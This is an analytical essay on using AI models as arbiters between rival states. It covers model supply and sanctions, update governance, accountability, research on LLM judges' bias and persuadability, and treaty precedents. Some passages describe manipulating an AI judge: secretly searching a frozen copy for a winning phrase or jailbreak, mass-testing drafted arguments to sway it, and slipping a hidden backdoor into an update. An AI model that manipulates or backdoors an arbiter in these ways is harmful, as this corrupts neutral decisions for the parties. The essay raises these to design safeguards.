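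Microsoft disputes this. Its president, Brad Smith, said the company had neither ended nor suspended its services to the court (heise online, *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*). Satariano and Smialek (2025) reported Microsoft as saying that the decision to suspend Khan's account was made in consultation with the court and that the company had since changed its policies. In February 2026 a Microsoft vice-president, Hugh Milward, told British MPs that the decision was the court's own (Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). Microsoft later apologised to the committee for an inaccuracy in its evidence and asked for a correction (Briefly, *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*). It still maintained that it had never suspended services to the court.

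Smith's denial concerns the court as a whole, so one official could still have lost an account. The versions of events differ on who made the decision, but in all of them the American sanctions led to it. Milward also told the MPs that Microsoft was willing to defend its government customers in American courts. Litigation could defeat an unlawful order, but Microsoft would have to obey a lawful one.

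The court decided to replace Microsoft's software with openDesk, according to heise online's *International Criminal Court Kicks Out Microsoft*. DW notes that the German government wholly owns openDesk's developer, ZenDiS. The change replaces a supplier under American law with one under German law, which is safer for the court as long as Germany supports its work. OpenDesk is also open source, so the court could keep running its own copy if that support ended.

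AI models may bring back the old dependence. In August 2026 the ICC's *AI model access of frontier models via an AI Gateway* (2026) invited companies to express interest in supplying the most advanced models through a single gateway. Such a gateway can pass requests to models from several companies, so the court could switch if one withdrew. It would offer less protection if all the companies came from one country, because that country's government could cut off every model.

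### Frozen or updated

A government that runs its own copy of an open-weight model is safe from a remote shutdown. But a copy that nobody changes goes out of date. For example, a model frozen in 2026 might misjudge videos forged with the tools of 2031.

Its weaknesses would also become known. Anthropic expects that people will eventually find a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards across a wide range of tasks. For an arbiter, the equivalent would be a phrase or style of argument that reliably wins. Belmar could spend years searching for one on its own copy and keep it secret until an important case arose.

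An update can fix a weakness, but the parties haven't yet accepted the updated system. When Fable returned in July, it had the same name but a new classifier to screen requests. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases but also stopped more harmless requests. Blocked requests went to an older model, Opus 4.8. If an arbiter worked this way, a different model might answer part of the case.

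Even an update that leaves accuracy unchanged can change who wins. Suppose the old and new versions are each right in 98% of cases but make their mistakes in different ones. They would then decide 4% of cases differently, or 20 disputes out of 500. A government that could run both versions on a pending case could vote for the one that ruled in its favour.

The treaty could reduce this temptation by requiring the version that was in force when the dispute began. That works badly if the update closes a security hole, because Belmar may know how to manipulate the old version. A small technical staff could be allowed to suspend the arbiter in such an emergency, but not to alter it. Even a suspension isn't wholly neutral, since the accused state usually has more to gain from delay.

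The governments would have to repeat their tests before adopting any new version of the arbiter, much as the CTBTO's members reviewed the NET-VISA software before accepting it.

### Who can block a change

The voting rule for updates determines who can hold one up:

| Rule for approving an update | Who can block it among 30 members | Who can block it if only Arden and Belmar are members |
|---|---|---|
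| All must agree | Any one member | Either government |
| Two-thirds must agree | Any 11 members | Either government |
| It stands unless all object | Only all 30 together | Only both together |

A state that fears a backdoor is safest under a unanimity rule, because it can refuse any version it can't check. Unanimity also lets one member hold up a useful update to get something else, much as the United States has withheld its consent to new Appellate Body judges during talks on reform. Though a blocked appointment leaves a seat empty, an AI arbiter's old version can keep running while the members disagree about an update. But if the treaty made each version expire after three years, any member could shut the arbiter down by refusing to approve the next one.

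A two-thirds rule prevents a single state from vetoing an update, but it may favour the side with more allies. Arden and its ten allies would control 11 of 30 votes, enough to block any update, while Belmar and its seven allies would control only eight, which is too few. The treaty could also require a majority within each camp, if the states could agree on who belonged to each. If the two rivals were the only voters, a two-thirds rule would require both to agree, just as unanimity would. If they added a chair with a third vote, the chair would decide every update on which they disagreed.

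The third rule is the one the WTO uses to adopt rulings, where it stops the losing party from blocking a decision. If it applied to updates, anyone allowed to propose an update would control the arbiter. Belmar could propose a version with a hidden backdoor, and Arden could not block it alone because Belmar would not object to its own proposal.

A sensible compromise might require unanimity for the mandate and standing instructions, because these can decide cases directly. Updates that pass agreed tests could go through with two-thirds of the votes and support from both camps.

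### Who answers for a wrong ruling

If the arbiter wrongly blamed Arden for the explosion, Arden might want an explanation, a correction and its money back. A model can't pay compensation or resign. The company that made it could blame the governments' instructions, while the governments could blame the company's training. One remedy is to assign responsibility along with each of the six powers, so that whoever wrote a faulty instruction or approved a faulty update answers for the result. The parties could also pay into a compensation fund beforehand, since they might never agree on which fault caused an error.

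Governments may prefer to have people approve each finding. The White House memorandum, for instance, keeps commanders and agency heads accountable for using AI lawfully. That can work inside one government, where a superior can dismiss these officials. Arden and Belmar have no common superior, so they would have to decide who appoints the people who approve findings and who can remove them.

Requiring people to ratify an AI arbiter's decisions restores human responsibility only if those people can realistically refuse. They need the evidence, time to study it and enough expertise to disagree with the AI's decision. Otherwise they take the blame for decisions they didn't really make.

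Reviewers who have a real choice about whether to accept the arbiter's findings can also make mistakes. Suppose the arbiter gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong. The reviewers correct half of those errors but also overturn 2% of the 950 correct findings, which adds 19 new errors. The total falls only from 50 to 44. If all 19 new errors favour Arden, the reviewers have made the process slightly more accurate but less neutral.

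Ratification gives governments another way to apply pressure. If reviewers must sign each finding, a state that can block their appointment can stop every finding without changing the model. Governments can also target individual reviewers. Khan lost his email account, and Quell reports that his British bank accounts were also blocked. JusticeInfo (2026) describes later American sanctions on four of the court's judges. Personal sanctions like these can't be used on a model, though a government can put pressure on its supplier.

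Reviewers would be harder to capture if findings took effect automatically unless the reviewers gave written reasons against them within, say, 30 days. A panel with no members then couldn't block anything. But a wrong finding would stand whenever the reviewers failed to act, even though nobody had approved it.

### The UN's scientific panel

States have shown how much they will accept from a shared body on AI. On 12 February 2026 the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2, with China in favour, to appoint 40 experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026) records that the United States and Paraguay voted against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained.

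The UN's AI panel will publish an annual report assessing existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. It doesn't judge whether a state has broken a rule, and no government has to act on its reports. The United States nevertheless called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and urged the UN to keep to its core missions. The US objected more to the existence of a UN body on AI than to the experts' accuracy, so better evidence that the panel was impartial would probably not have changed the US vote.

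China urged the panel to treat capacity-building (helping countries develop their own skills and institutions) as a core issue. Its support shows that it will join a shared advisory body, but is weak evidence that it would accept an adverse finding, because the panel can't make one. AP (2026) reported that the UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, said the panel would let all member states "engage on an equal footing". This appeals more to governments without leading AI companies than to the United States, which already has better access to information about the most advanced models.

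No single government could block the appointment of the panel's experts. According to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, and the experts chosen serve in a personal capacity. The General Assembly then voted on his list as a whole, which protected individual experts from a veto but also left governments no way to reject only one of them. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because of the expert Russia had nominated. It said this expert had close links to Russian institutions and helped to run a state-owned bank.

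## How accurately and evenly AI systems decide disputes

Governments will want to know how often an AI arbiter is right and whether its errors favour one side, no matter how they share control of it. Researchers have begun to test language models on cases that human judges have decided under similar conditions. The newest models tested follow legal rules very closely, but a skilful advocate can still sway them.

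### A war-crimes appeal

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran 2026, first posted in January 2025) reused an experiment based on a real appeal at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A general had supplied an army that committed atrocities. The legal question was whether he was guilty of aiding its crimes if he had not specifically directed his help towards them. Two rulings by the tribunal's appeal judges gave opposite answers, and each participant saw only one of them. The experiment also varied the defendant's background and attitude, which should have made no legal difference. He was either a Croat who regretted the war and later worked for reconciliation, or a Serb who mocked the tribunal.

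Other researchers had already put the appeal to 31 American federal judges and 91 law students. Posner and Saran gave it to OpenAI's GPT-4o, 25 times in each of four versions. Working back from the differences they published gives these shares of decisions that upheld the conviction:

| Defendant, and what the earlier ruling supported | GPT-4o | Judges | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic, conviction | 100% | 40% | 91% |
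| Unsympathetic, conviction | 96% | 100% | 92% |
| Sympathetic, acquittal | 80% | 83% | 60% |
| Unsympathetic, acquittal | 72% | 88% | 61% |

The judges were harder on the unsympathetic defendant, although none mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. GPT-4o showed no significant effect of sympathy. Each row includes only about eight judges, so the percentages for judges are rough. The sympathetic defendant was also always a Croat and the unsympathetic one always a Serb, so the experiment can't separate reactions to character from reactions to nationality, a distinction that would matter to a government worried about national bias.

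Posner and Saran conclude that GPT-4o applied precedent correctly. That seems generous, since it still upheld 76% of convictions when the earlier ruling pointed to acquittal. The ruling was not legally binding, and Posner and Saran suspect that GPT-4o leaned towards upholding whatever the lower court had decided. Newer models followed precedent more strictly. Google's Gemini 3 Pro differed from the judges by about 60 percentage points on average, close to the 58 points for a model that always followed precedent.

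Small changes in the set-up had odd effects. GPT-4o ignored an instruction to take sympathy into account. But the defendant's character began to affect its answers when Posner and Saran asked it to assess the trial court as a legal scholar instead of ruling as a judge. GPT-4.1 followed precedent at one setting for randomness and tended to go against it at a slightly lower one. Two governments could therefore agree on a model and still get different rulings because of a setting that neither thought important.

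### Perfect marks in a car-accident case

*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) repeated an experiment with 61 federal judges on a more ordinary dispute. A passenger suffered injuries worth $750,000 in a car accident. Kansas law capped her compensation at $250,000, while Nebraska law had no cap. Some participants sat as a court in Wyoming, which applies the law of the state where the accident happened. Others sat in South Dakota, which applies the law of the state with "the most significant relationship" to the case. The experimenters took this to mean the state where the driver and passenger both lived.

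In all 200 runs, GPT-5 gave the answer the experimenters considered correct, while the judges did so 52% of the time. The judges applied the cap in 31% of cases, although the law required it in 46%, so they seem to have disliked it.

The gap in accuracy may be smaller than it looks. South Dakota's legal test lists several factors, and Posner and Saran doubt that a judge who gave more weight to one of them, the place of the injury, was necessarily wrong. The 200 runs also covered only eight versions of one dispute, so they can't give an error rate for disputes in general. Because the facts were already settled, the runs didn't test whether a model can work out disputed facts, such as who fired a mortar.

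GPT-4.1 scored 50% by always choosing the state where the two people lived, not by guessing. It was therefore right in every South Dakota case and wrong in every Wyoming one. An arbiter that decides this way could favour the same kind of party every time.

### Who would want a strict arbiter?

Exporters would probably have welcomed a model that strictly followed precedent in the World Trade Organization's disputes over zeroing. Once the Appellate Body had ruled against the method, such a model would have done the same in similar cases. That would have alarmed the United States, which wanted rulings to follow the treaty's text strictly, even if this meant ignoring precedent.

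Governments can also disagree about how strictly an arbiter should apply rules in exceptional circumstances. A strict arbiter might find that Iran owed inspectors access even to its bombed nuclear sites, and Iran would object that the arbiter had ignored its reason for refusing.

A strict arbiter also gives power to whoever assembles its legal materials. In the war-crimes experiment, both earlier rulings were genuine, and a model that always followed precedent would have convicted or acquitted depending on which one the researchers put in the file. Arden and Belmar would need to agree before the explosion at the customs post on the list of past rulings and how much weight the arbiter should give them.

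### The same case, decided twice

*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) is an early test of consistency, now mainly of historical interest. Three models each answered 500 legal questions 20 times. The questions came from American appeals on which the judges had split. Although the models were set to be as predictable as possible, Claude 3.5 gave conflicting answers to 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o to 43% and Gemini 1.5 to 50.4%. A legal expert who compared some of the contradictory answers found no unsound reasoning in them, only differences in how much weight each argument received.

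More recent models give more consistent verdicts when nobody argues with them. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested nine on tasks such as deciding whether a text was toxic or whether a machine had written it. Repeating a request, adding random characters or swapping the order of two arguments changed 2–9% of verdicts. The tasks were not legal cases, and the researchers chose items likely to cause uncertainty.

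*JudgeSense* (2026) also found that rewording the prompt reduced agreement on all four kinds of task it gave to 25 models, even after allowing for how often each model's answers varied without rewording. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a model's verdict matched its own earlier verdict 86% of the time and another model's verdict 76% of the time. The choice of model may therefore affect the outcome of a case more than random variation between runs of the same model.

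The order in which a model reads the two sides can change who wins a hard legal case. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested 20 model set-ups on 15 appeals that had divided the original judges in the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed the winner in 11% of trials with the steadiest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and in 58% with the least steady, a small version of GPT-5. Arden and Belmar could have the arbiter decide every case in both orders and send the case to human judges if the answers differed, which would happen in about one hard case in nine with the steadiest model.

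### National slant

A model's errors may hurt one party more than another if its answers depend on whose language the question is in. *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (Li, Haider and Callison-Burch, 2023) introduced BorderLines, a dataset covering 251 disputed territories, with questions about each one written in the claimants' languages. GPT-4, now an old model, named the country in control 76.9% of the time when asked in that country's language and 63.2% of the time when asked in a rival claimant's. It assigned Crimea to Russia when asked in Russian and to Ukraine when asked in Ukrainian.

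Telling GPT-4 to answer as a United Nations peacekeeper roughly halved the overall gap, and it then assigned Crimea to Ukraine in both languages. But the same instruction made its answers about the Golan Heights less consistent. It had named Israel in both Hebrew and Arabic, but as a peacekeeper it still named Israel in Hebrew and switched to Syria in Arabic.

AI models' answers can still depend on the language of the question. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) put ten questions about Taiwan's sovereignty to 17 models and found that 15 took different positions in Chinese and English. Every Chinese model failed the test, and Alibaba's Qwen3 Max scored zero in both languages. However, the benchmark counts one side's position in the dispute as correct. A score of zero shows that the model rejects that position, which Beijing would not regard as an error.

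Outside questions of sovereignty, a model's country of origin poorly predicts its bias. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) gave two surveys of moral and social values to ten Chinese and ten American models. All 20 answered more like Americans than like Chinese people, and asking in Chinese made a slight difference. *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (2026) found that four models almost always ranked the United States above an unbiased reference and China below it.

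*PowerBench* (2026) tested how readily 24 models helped with requests that would shift power between countries. American and Chinese models showed geopolitical bias in the same direction. When the researchers swapped two neutral countries, they found no bias beyond chance. China could therefore object to a Chinese-built arbiter as well as an American one.

A slant is harder to interpret when the test has no correct answers. In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) gave seven models, all since superseded, 400 invented scenarios, such as a quarrel over a border treaty, with the names of real countries inserted. The models often recommended less forceful action to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain.

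It is unclear whom this favours. An adviser that urges the United States to attack may not be helping it, but an arbiter with the same tendency might be more likely to excuse an American attack as reasonable. Jensen and colleagues say such questions often have no objectively correct answer, so the results show a difference in treatment but not which recommendation was wrong.

Arden and Belmar could still test for slant without knowing the right answer. They could swap the two countries' names throughout the case file on the explosion and run it again. If the arbiter blamed Arden both times, the names would be influencing the finding. This test works for a mortar attack, where the names shouldn't matter, but not for Crimea, because swapping Russia and Ukraine would also require rewriting the history on which their claims depend. But if an arbiter gives Crimea to a different country depending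 on the language of the question, at least one of its answers must be wrong.

When an answer is the same in every language but one side disputes it, more testing won't show whether it is an error. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) criticises the assumption that a contested legal term has a single correct meaning that a capable model can supply. Its example is whether an ambulance counts as a "vehicle" under a rule that bans vehicles from a park. If Arden and Belmar asked whether a 120-millimetre mortar is a "heavy weapon", a plain yes would hide that both readings were defensible. The arbiter could be required to report both readings, but the governments would then have to settle the meaning themselves.

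### Rehearsing on a copy of the judge

Lawyers study judges' past rulings and practise in front of colleagues. With an AI arbiter, a party could practise on an exact copy of the judge as often as it liked, and file only the argument that worked best.

Suppose Arden did fire the mortar, and an ordinary written defence still has a 30% chance of winning. One draft in a hundred suits the model so well that its chance is 70%. If Arden's lawyers write ten drafts, the chance that any of them is that good is only about 10%. If Arden has another AI model write 1,000, it can expect about ten. To find them, Arden tests each draft against 100 versions of what Belmar might file. Ordinary drafts win about 30 of these trials and the best win about 70, so they are easy to tell apart. The search takes 100,000 runs, which cost $100,000 at a dollar each. Arden's chance of escaping blame more than doubles, although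 the evidence hasn't changed.

Suttle and Lillis offer the closest evidence that arguments can have such an effect, though no party in their experiment rehearsed on a copy. They randomly assigned four models of varying skill to either side of the 15 appeals and had them write 1,200 arguments. If only the merits had counted, each advocate would have won half the time, but the stronger advocate won 58–71% of the time on average, depending on the judge model. When the strongest faced the weakest, it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time.

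A good judge should be swayed to some extent by better advocacy, since a better argument may reveal something true about the case. Suttle and Lillis point out that a judge whom nobody can persuade has not given the parties a fair hearing. But when they gave the advocates the lawyers' arguments from the real cases, the gap between strong and weak advocates barely narrowed. This suggests that the weaker advocates mostly lacked something other than the right legal points.

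The Meta experiment shows how much an advocate can gain from seeing a judge's reactions. When researchers repeated the same mild objection for ten turns, the judging models kept their original verdict about 80% of the time. When another AI model read each reply and adapted its next argument, the judging models kept it only about half the time. Where the researchers had a correct answer, most changes were for the worse. Even if a real arbiter refused to talk to the parties after they filed, a party with a copy of the model could hold the whole conversation privately beforehand and put the most effective argument into its first filing.

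#### Secret models, panels and equal access

Keeping the model secret would stop the parties from rehearsing on it, but also from inspecting it. The developer would still have a copy, so Belmar would have the most to fear if the developer was in Arden. The parties might also still get useful practice on other models. In Suttle and Lillis's experiment, GPT-5.1 was the most persuasive advocate overall across the judge models, so an argument developed on one model may well work on another.

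Arden and Belmar could instead approve five models and pick one by lot after both sides have filed. If Arden's best draft has a 70% chance of winning with the model it practised on and 35% with each of the others, its overall chance falls to 42%. Arden could practise on all five, but drafts that suit every model should be rarer than drafts that suit one.

Having a panel of models vote would help if they made different mistakes. If three models each had a 10% chance of error and their errors were unrelated, a majority would be wrong only 2.8% of the time. In practice, their errors are partly related. The three models that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested agreed with one another on 70–79% of answers but with the courts on only 46–54%, so they probably shared some leanings. But the models mostly wavered on different questions. A panel should therefore reduce random variation more than a shared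 slant, such as the preference for American values in all 20 models surveyed.

Giving both governments a copy of the AI system and the same amount of computing power would remove the most obvious unfairness. It might also help them settle, since each could predict the ruling. If they filed sealed statements at the same time, neither could tailor its argument to the other's actual words. But the side with the better method of searching for persuasive arguments would still have an advantage, and each side would have a reason to keep secret any weakness it found in the system. Limiting both sides to short factual entries in a fixed form would leave less room for persuasion, but it might exclude a point that mattered.

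### Judges' objections, and how well humans do

US Chief Justice John Roberts wrote in 2023, "I predict that human judges will be around for a while." Other judges have experimented with AI, including Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge who used ChatGPT to test the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" but did not let it decide the case. Paar (2026), in *Justice Not Found*, accepts that AI can sound like a judge but denies that it can do the job effectively.

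Human judges sometimes depart from a rule when following it would lead to a bad result. Posner and Saran think this flexibility may help the public accept the law, and they see it as a reason for caution about AI judges. But an international arbiter lacks a national judge's standing to correct the law. Posner and Saran also argue that GPT-4o must be a worse judge than the professionals because its decisions resembled the students'. That inference is weak, because students may be worse judges in most respects and still be better at ignoring a defendant's charm.

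Human tribunals are also inconsistent. The 61 judges in the car-accident experiment split almost evenly between the designated answer and the other one. In the war-crimes experiment, three of the 31 judges gave reasons for upholding the conviction and then voted to overturn it, a slip GPT-4o never made, although the judges had only an hour to decide. Judges at the International Court of Justice usually side with their own country. In an interview about her work on AI in adjudication, the legal scholar Courtney Cox says that machines may struggle to explain their decisions, but so do humans, especially when they are unsure what they ought to do (Frazier and Cox (2026), in *Scaling Laws*).

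Human and machine variation still differ in ways that matter to the losing side. Sixty-one judges make different mistakes, while a single model used in every case may repeat the same one. But the parties can measure a model's variation before agreeing to use it, and they can run a case 20 times and take the majority decision, which no court would let them do with a judge. A coin has no bias, but Virginia's Supreme Court permanently removed a judge who had tossed one in a child-custody case.

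### Accuracy is not acceptance

Posner and Saran doubt that politicians or voters would tolerate a machine judge they could not influence through appointments. Their experiments did not test this prediction. The driver and passenger in the car accident were fictional, so GPT-5's decision did not require anyone to pay $750,000.

Earlier experience with technical arbiters gives some support to their doubt. Accuracy alone did not persuade India's cricket board in 2012, and it would not have satisfied Norwegian football supporters. A poll in which most people in Arden said an AI judge would be fair would be weak evidence of what their government would do after a ruling against it. The government would be answering to voters who had just learned that an AI system's ruling had held their army responsible for two deaths.

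## Which disputes states might put to an AI system

Before Arden and Belmar can accept or reject a ruling, they have to agree on who should make it. India and Pakistan have argued since 2016 over who should decide a dispute about dams, even though their treaty has one procedure for technical disagreements and another for legal ones. Two governments that gave an AI system the technical questions and left the legal ones to people could end up in the same argument.

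### An engineer or a court

India and Pakistan share the Indus basin under the 1960 *Indus Waters Treaty*, which the World Bank helped negotiate. Pakistan has the three western rivers, but India may build hydroelectric plants on them within strict design limits. Under Article IX, commissioners from the two countries first try to settle any question themselves. If they fail, an engineer called the Neutral Expert decides "differences" on a list of technical subjects, and a Court of Arbitration decides other "disputes".

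Pakistan first asked for a Neutral Expert in January 2005, to examine India's Baglihar dam, and the World Bank appointed Raymond Lafitte, a Swiss professor. One disagreement was about pondage, the water a plant may store to produce more power when demand is high. India's design allowed 37.5 million cubic metres, while Pakistan calculated a limit of 6.22 million. In February 2007 Lafitte set the limit at 32.56 million, 13% below India's figure and more than five times Pakistan's. He also required India to raise the plant's water intakes by three metres.

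Both governments accepted the decision, and each presented it as a success. The Embassy of India's *Baglihar Dam cleared by neutral expert* (2007) stressed that Lafitte had upheld the overall design. India's engineers disagreed with his approach to the intakes but expected to make the change easily. Business Recorder's *Baglihar dam design violates treaty* (2007) reported that Pakistan's water minister urged India to respect the binding decision. Because India had to change so little, its compliance is weak evidence that it would have accepted a serious defeat.

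Lafitte's reasoning caused more trouble than his numbers. To judge the dam's gates, he had to interpret phrases such as "sound and economical design", and he decided that they allowed techniques unknown in 1960. The Hindu reported that Pakistan later complained that he had gone outside the treaty and that India was using his decision as a precedent for new plants. In 2013 a Court of Arbitration let India divert a river for its Kishenganga plant but limited how far it could lower reservoirs to flush out sediment, and that limit conflicted with part of Lafitte's decision.

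In August 2016 Pakistan asked for a court to examine the designs of Kishenganga and a newer plant, Ratle. Less than three weeks later, India asked for a Neutral Expert. Each government probably preferred the kind of arbiter that had last helped it. Pakistan also wanted principles that would apply to all of India's future plants (Sanan, 2025, *The Indus Waters Treaty*). The World Bank had no power to decide which procedure should come first (World Bank, 2018). It paused both for more than five years, then in October 2022 appointed a Neutral Expert, Michel Lino, and a chairman for the court.

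The court ruled in July 2023 that it was competent to hear the case, and Lino ruled in January 2025 that he was too. An article reproduced by the Embassy of India, Thimphu (2026) sets out India's position that a dispute exists only if the matter falls outside the expert's list or the expert says it is a dispute. According to Sanan, the court answered that India couldn't reserve the power to interpret the treaty for itself, and that Pakistan had asked for arbitration before any expert was at work. Article IX partly supports both sides, because either commissioner may send a listed matter to the expert, but the article blocks the court only while an expert is dealing with it.

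The two arbiters' work overlaps on pondage. The court issued an award on the subject in May 2026, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Renders Award Concerning Maximum Pondage* (2026). Lino still has to decide whether the pondage at the two plants complies with the treaty.

#### After India suspended the treaty

On 22 April 2025 attackers killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. The next day India put the Indus Waters Treaty "in abeyance" until Pakistan ended its alleged support for cross-border terrorism. India then asked Lino to suspend his proceedings. He refused because this would let one party decide when the case stopped and resumed, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Indus Waters Treaty Neutral Expert Proceedings* (2026). India withdrew from the case, which it had started itself. In January 2025 it had welcomed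 Lino's ruling on his competence as a vindication, The Wire reported.

Lino continued without India, but his mandate was narrow. In April 2025 he had found that he couldn't order India to pause work at Ratle, though he warned that India might have to modify finished concrete. The court ordered a partial halt on 31 August 2026. India may not pour concrete above set levels on the dam and its power intake until 90 days after Lino's final decision. Ahmed and Saaliq (2026), in *Hague arbitration panel says India must honor water-sharing treaty with Pakistan*, say that decision should come in July 2027.

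The court also ruled unanimously that India's suspension had no legal effect. ThePrint's *Indus Waters Treaty & Hague ruling* (2026) explains that the treaty stays in force until both governments agree to change or end it. The court held that the alleged support for terrorism, even if true, would not be a material breach of a treaty about water. India called the court "illegally constituted" and rejected the award. On 20 November its foreign ministry said there was "absolutely no change" in its position (Bishnu J, *India says no change in Indus Waters Treaty position*, 2026).

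India's dispute with the court is about mandate and appointment, and it began long before the attack. But India withdrew from Lino's proceedings because of its wider conflict with Pakistan. He was the kind of arbiter India had asked for, and it had praised his ruling only months earlier. Iran's refusal of inspections since June 2025 similarly has more to do with war than with the inspectors' methods. India would probably have stopped cooperating at the same time with a machine that calculated pondage perfectly.

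Arden and Belmar could still avoid the earlier part of the quarrel. They could list the exact questions the AI system may answer, such as which bank a shell came from, and name one person or panel to decide whether a new question is on the list. They would have to do this before either government knew which arbiter was likely to favour it.

### Monitoring ceasefires and drafting awards

Hala Systems, an American technology company, has used sensors and satellite images to follow fighting in Yemen and Ukraine. It became known for a warning system in Syria that estimated where military aircraft were heading and alerted civilians. Such a system can save lives without any government accepting its findings, so its success wouldn't show that it could serve as an arbiter.

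Monitoring by consent has a longer record in eastern Ukraine. From 2014 to 2022 the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose members include Russia and Ukraine, had unarmed observers there with cameras, drones and satellite images. In 2017 alone they recorded about 400,000 ceasefire violations, most of them individual explosions or bursts of fire. They generally reported what they saw and heard without ruling on who was to blame. People on the ground jammed and shot at the drones, and the fighting continued. The OSCE decides by consensus, so Russia was able to end the mission by refusing to renew its mandate in March 2022. Better image analysis would have helped the observers count explosions but would not have given either side a reason to stop firing.

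Commercial arbitration has gone further towards letting AI decide. In November 2025 the non-profit American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that can be decided from documents alone. Both parties have to opt in. The system summarises their claims, lets them check the summary, analyses the evidence and drafts an award. A human arbitrator then reviews the draft, revises it where necessary and issues the award.

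Governments could better judge acceptance by comparing how often losing companies challenge the system's awards in court with how often they challenge awards that humans wrote alone. The number of cases the system handles and the time it saves would be weak evidence of acceptance. Governments would also need to know how often the reviewers change a draft. If reviewers changed only one in a hundred, the drafts might be excellent or the reviewers might be approving them without much thought. The association could find out by inserting errors into practice cases and counting how many the reviewers caught. Even good results might not apply to states, because they would come from companies whose property a court can seize if they don't pay.

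### Counting bombers without inspectors

Morić and Korda (2025), in *Inspections without Inspectors*, proposed a more modest use of AI between nuclear rivals. They wanted the United States and Russia to keep New START's limits after the treaty expired in February 2026, without the on-site inspections that Russia opposes. The two governments would resume exchanging data, promise not to interfere with each other's satellites, and leave some weapons visible from space.

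For example, a host could open a missile silo's doors as a satellite passed overhead, to show the other side whether the silo held a missile. It could also paint identifying codes on bombers and mobile launchers, and uncover the tip of a missile to show how many warheads it carried. A satellite couldn't tell a real warhead from a decoy, but the count would set an upper limit on the number of real warheads.

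AI has a small part in this plan. Software would help find, classify and count bombers in optical and radar images. Morić and Korda's cover shows aircraft that software detected in 2020 radar images of a Russian air base. This demonstrates the method but gives no error rate.

A counting rule makes the software's job easier. New START counted every nuclear bomber as one warhead, although a bomber can carry several, so the software could count aircraft without estimating what each one carried. If 40 bombers stood on a runway and the software missed two, it would report 38 warheads. The host could point to the painted codes of the two it missed, and the monitor could look at the picture again.

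Morić and Korda point to the SALT II agreement of 1979, which the US Senate never ratified. The US and Soviet governments observed it until 1986 and used satellites and other intelligence to check each other. Morić and Korda accept that their scheme wouldn't remove all uncertainty, but expect it to be easier to negotiate than inspections. The scheme also avoids much of the problem of provenance, because each government could use its own satellites and AI software to reach its own judgment, and wouldn't have to accept a finding by the other's model.

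### Twelve shells on a village

Suppose Arden and Belmar agree to a ceasefire after the explosion at the customs post. At 03:40 one night, twelve shells land in a Belmar village.

#### Detecting the shells

Suppose microphones and seismometers on both banks of a river record twelve blasts. Arden might claim that Belmar forged the recordings, or that the network missed Belmar's own fire an hour earlier. Signatures from both governments on the data would answer the first claim. Answering the second would require test results showing that the network detects fire from each bank about equally well.

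#### Estimating where they came from

A model uses the sound of the gun and the shape of the craters to estimate that the gun stood 1,200 metres inside Arden, with a standard error of 800 metres. The river is therefore 1.5 standard errors from the estimate. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the model has no other information, there is about a 93% chance that the gun was on Arden's side. The ceasefire requires 95%, so the system reports that the origin is undetermined.

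An hour later the same gun fires again, and the model gives the same estimate. If the two errors are unrelated, averaging the estimates cuts the standard error to about 570 metres and raises the probability to 98%. But if an unusual wind distorted both estimates the same way, the second adds very little information. Someone has to decide whether the errors are related, and in this case that decision determines whether Arden is blamed.

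Arden could also dispute the model's stated error. To test it, each army could fire 30 practice rounds into empty ground from positions the other side has surveyed. For each round, the model would mark an area with a stated 90% chance of containing the gun, so the gun should be inside the area for about 27 of each army's rounds. If it was inside for 27 of Arden's rounds but only 21 of Belmar's, the model would be overconfident about Belmar's guns, since a result that poor would happen by chance only about once in 500 such tests. Arden might then be blamed for some of Belmar's stray shells.

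Even a correct location doesn't identify who fired, so Arden could blame a militia. The governments could agree beforehand that each is responsible for all fire from its territory, but a government that didn't control its border might refuse.

#### Ruling on the breach

Now suppose Arden admits that its army fired but says it was responding to a Belmar drone. If the ceasefire allows self-defence, somebody has to decide whether firing twelve shells at a village qualifies. If an AI system ruled against Arden, Arden could dismiss the ruling as one of two defensible readings. A human panel with a chair chosen in advance might have more authority, though Arden could make the same complaint about the panel's ruling.

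The drafters could instead define every shell that crosses the river as a breach, whoever fired first. That would leave almost nothing to interpret. However, both armies would give up the right to claim self-defence, and the one that expected to be attacked would lose more.

#### Setting the consequence

If the arbiter chose a penalty after the attack, Arden could call it excessive. The states would have less to argue about if they agreed on a schedule of penalties beforehand. For instance, the ceasefire might require a state that broke it to pay $1 million for each shell it fired and move its guns back five kilometres for 30 days.

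The money could come from a deposit that both governments had made in a third country, so Belmar would receive $12 million without Arden having to make a further decision to comply. American claimants received Iranian money held abroad in a similar way. But Arden would have to move the guns itself, and it might refuse because it feared that Belmar would attack while they were out of range. To ease that fear, Belmar could offer to pull its own guns back too. More accurate sensors wouldn't help with it unless they could also warn of an attack.

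### Instrument, adviser or judge

An AI system could have any of three roles in this case:

| Role | What the system does | Discretion it needs | What Arden can do if it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument | Reports where the gun stood, with an error | Little, if the parties fix the method beforehand | Dispute what the reading means |
| Adviser | Recommends whether the attack was a breach, with reasons | A lot if the rule is vague | Ask the human panel to reject the advice |
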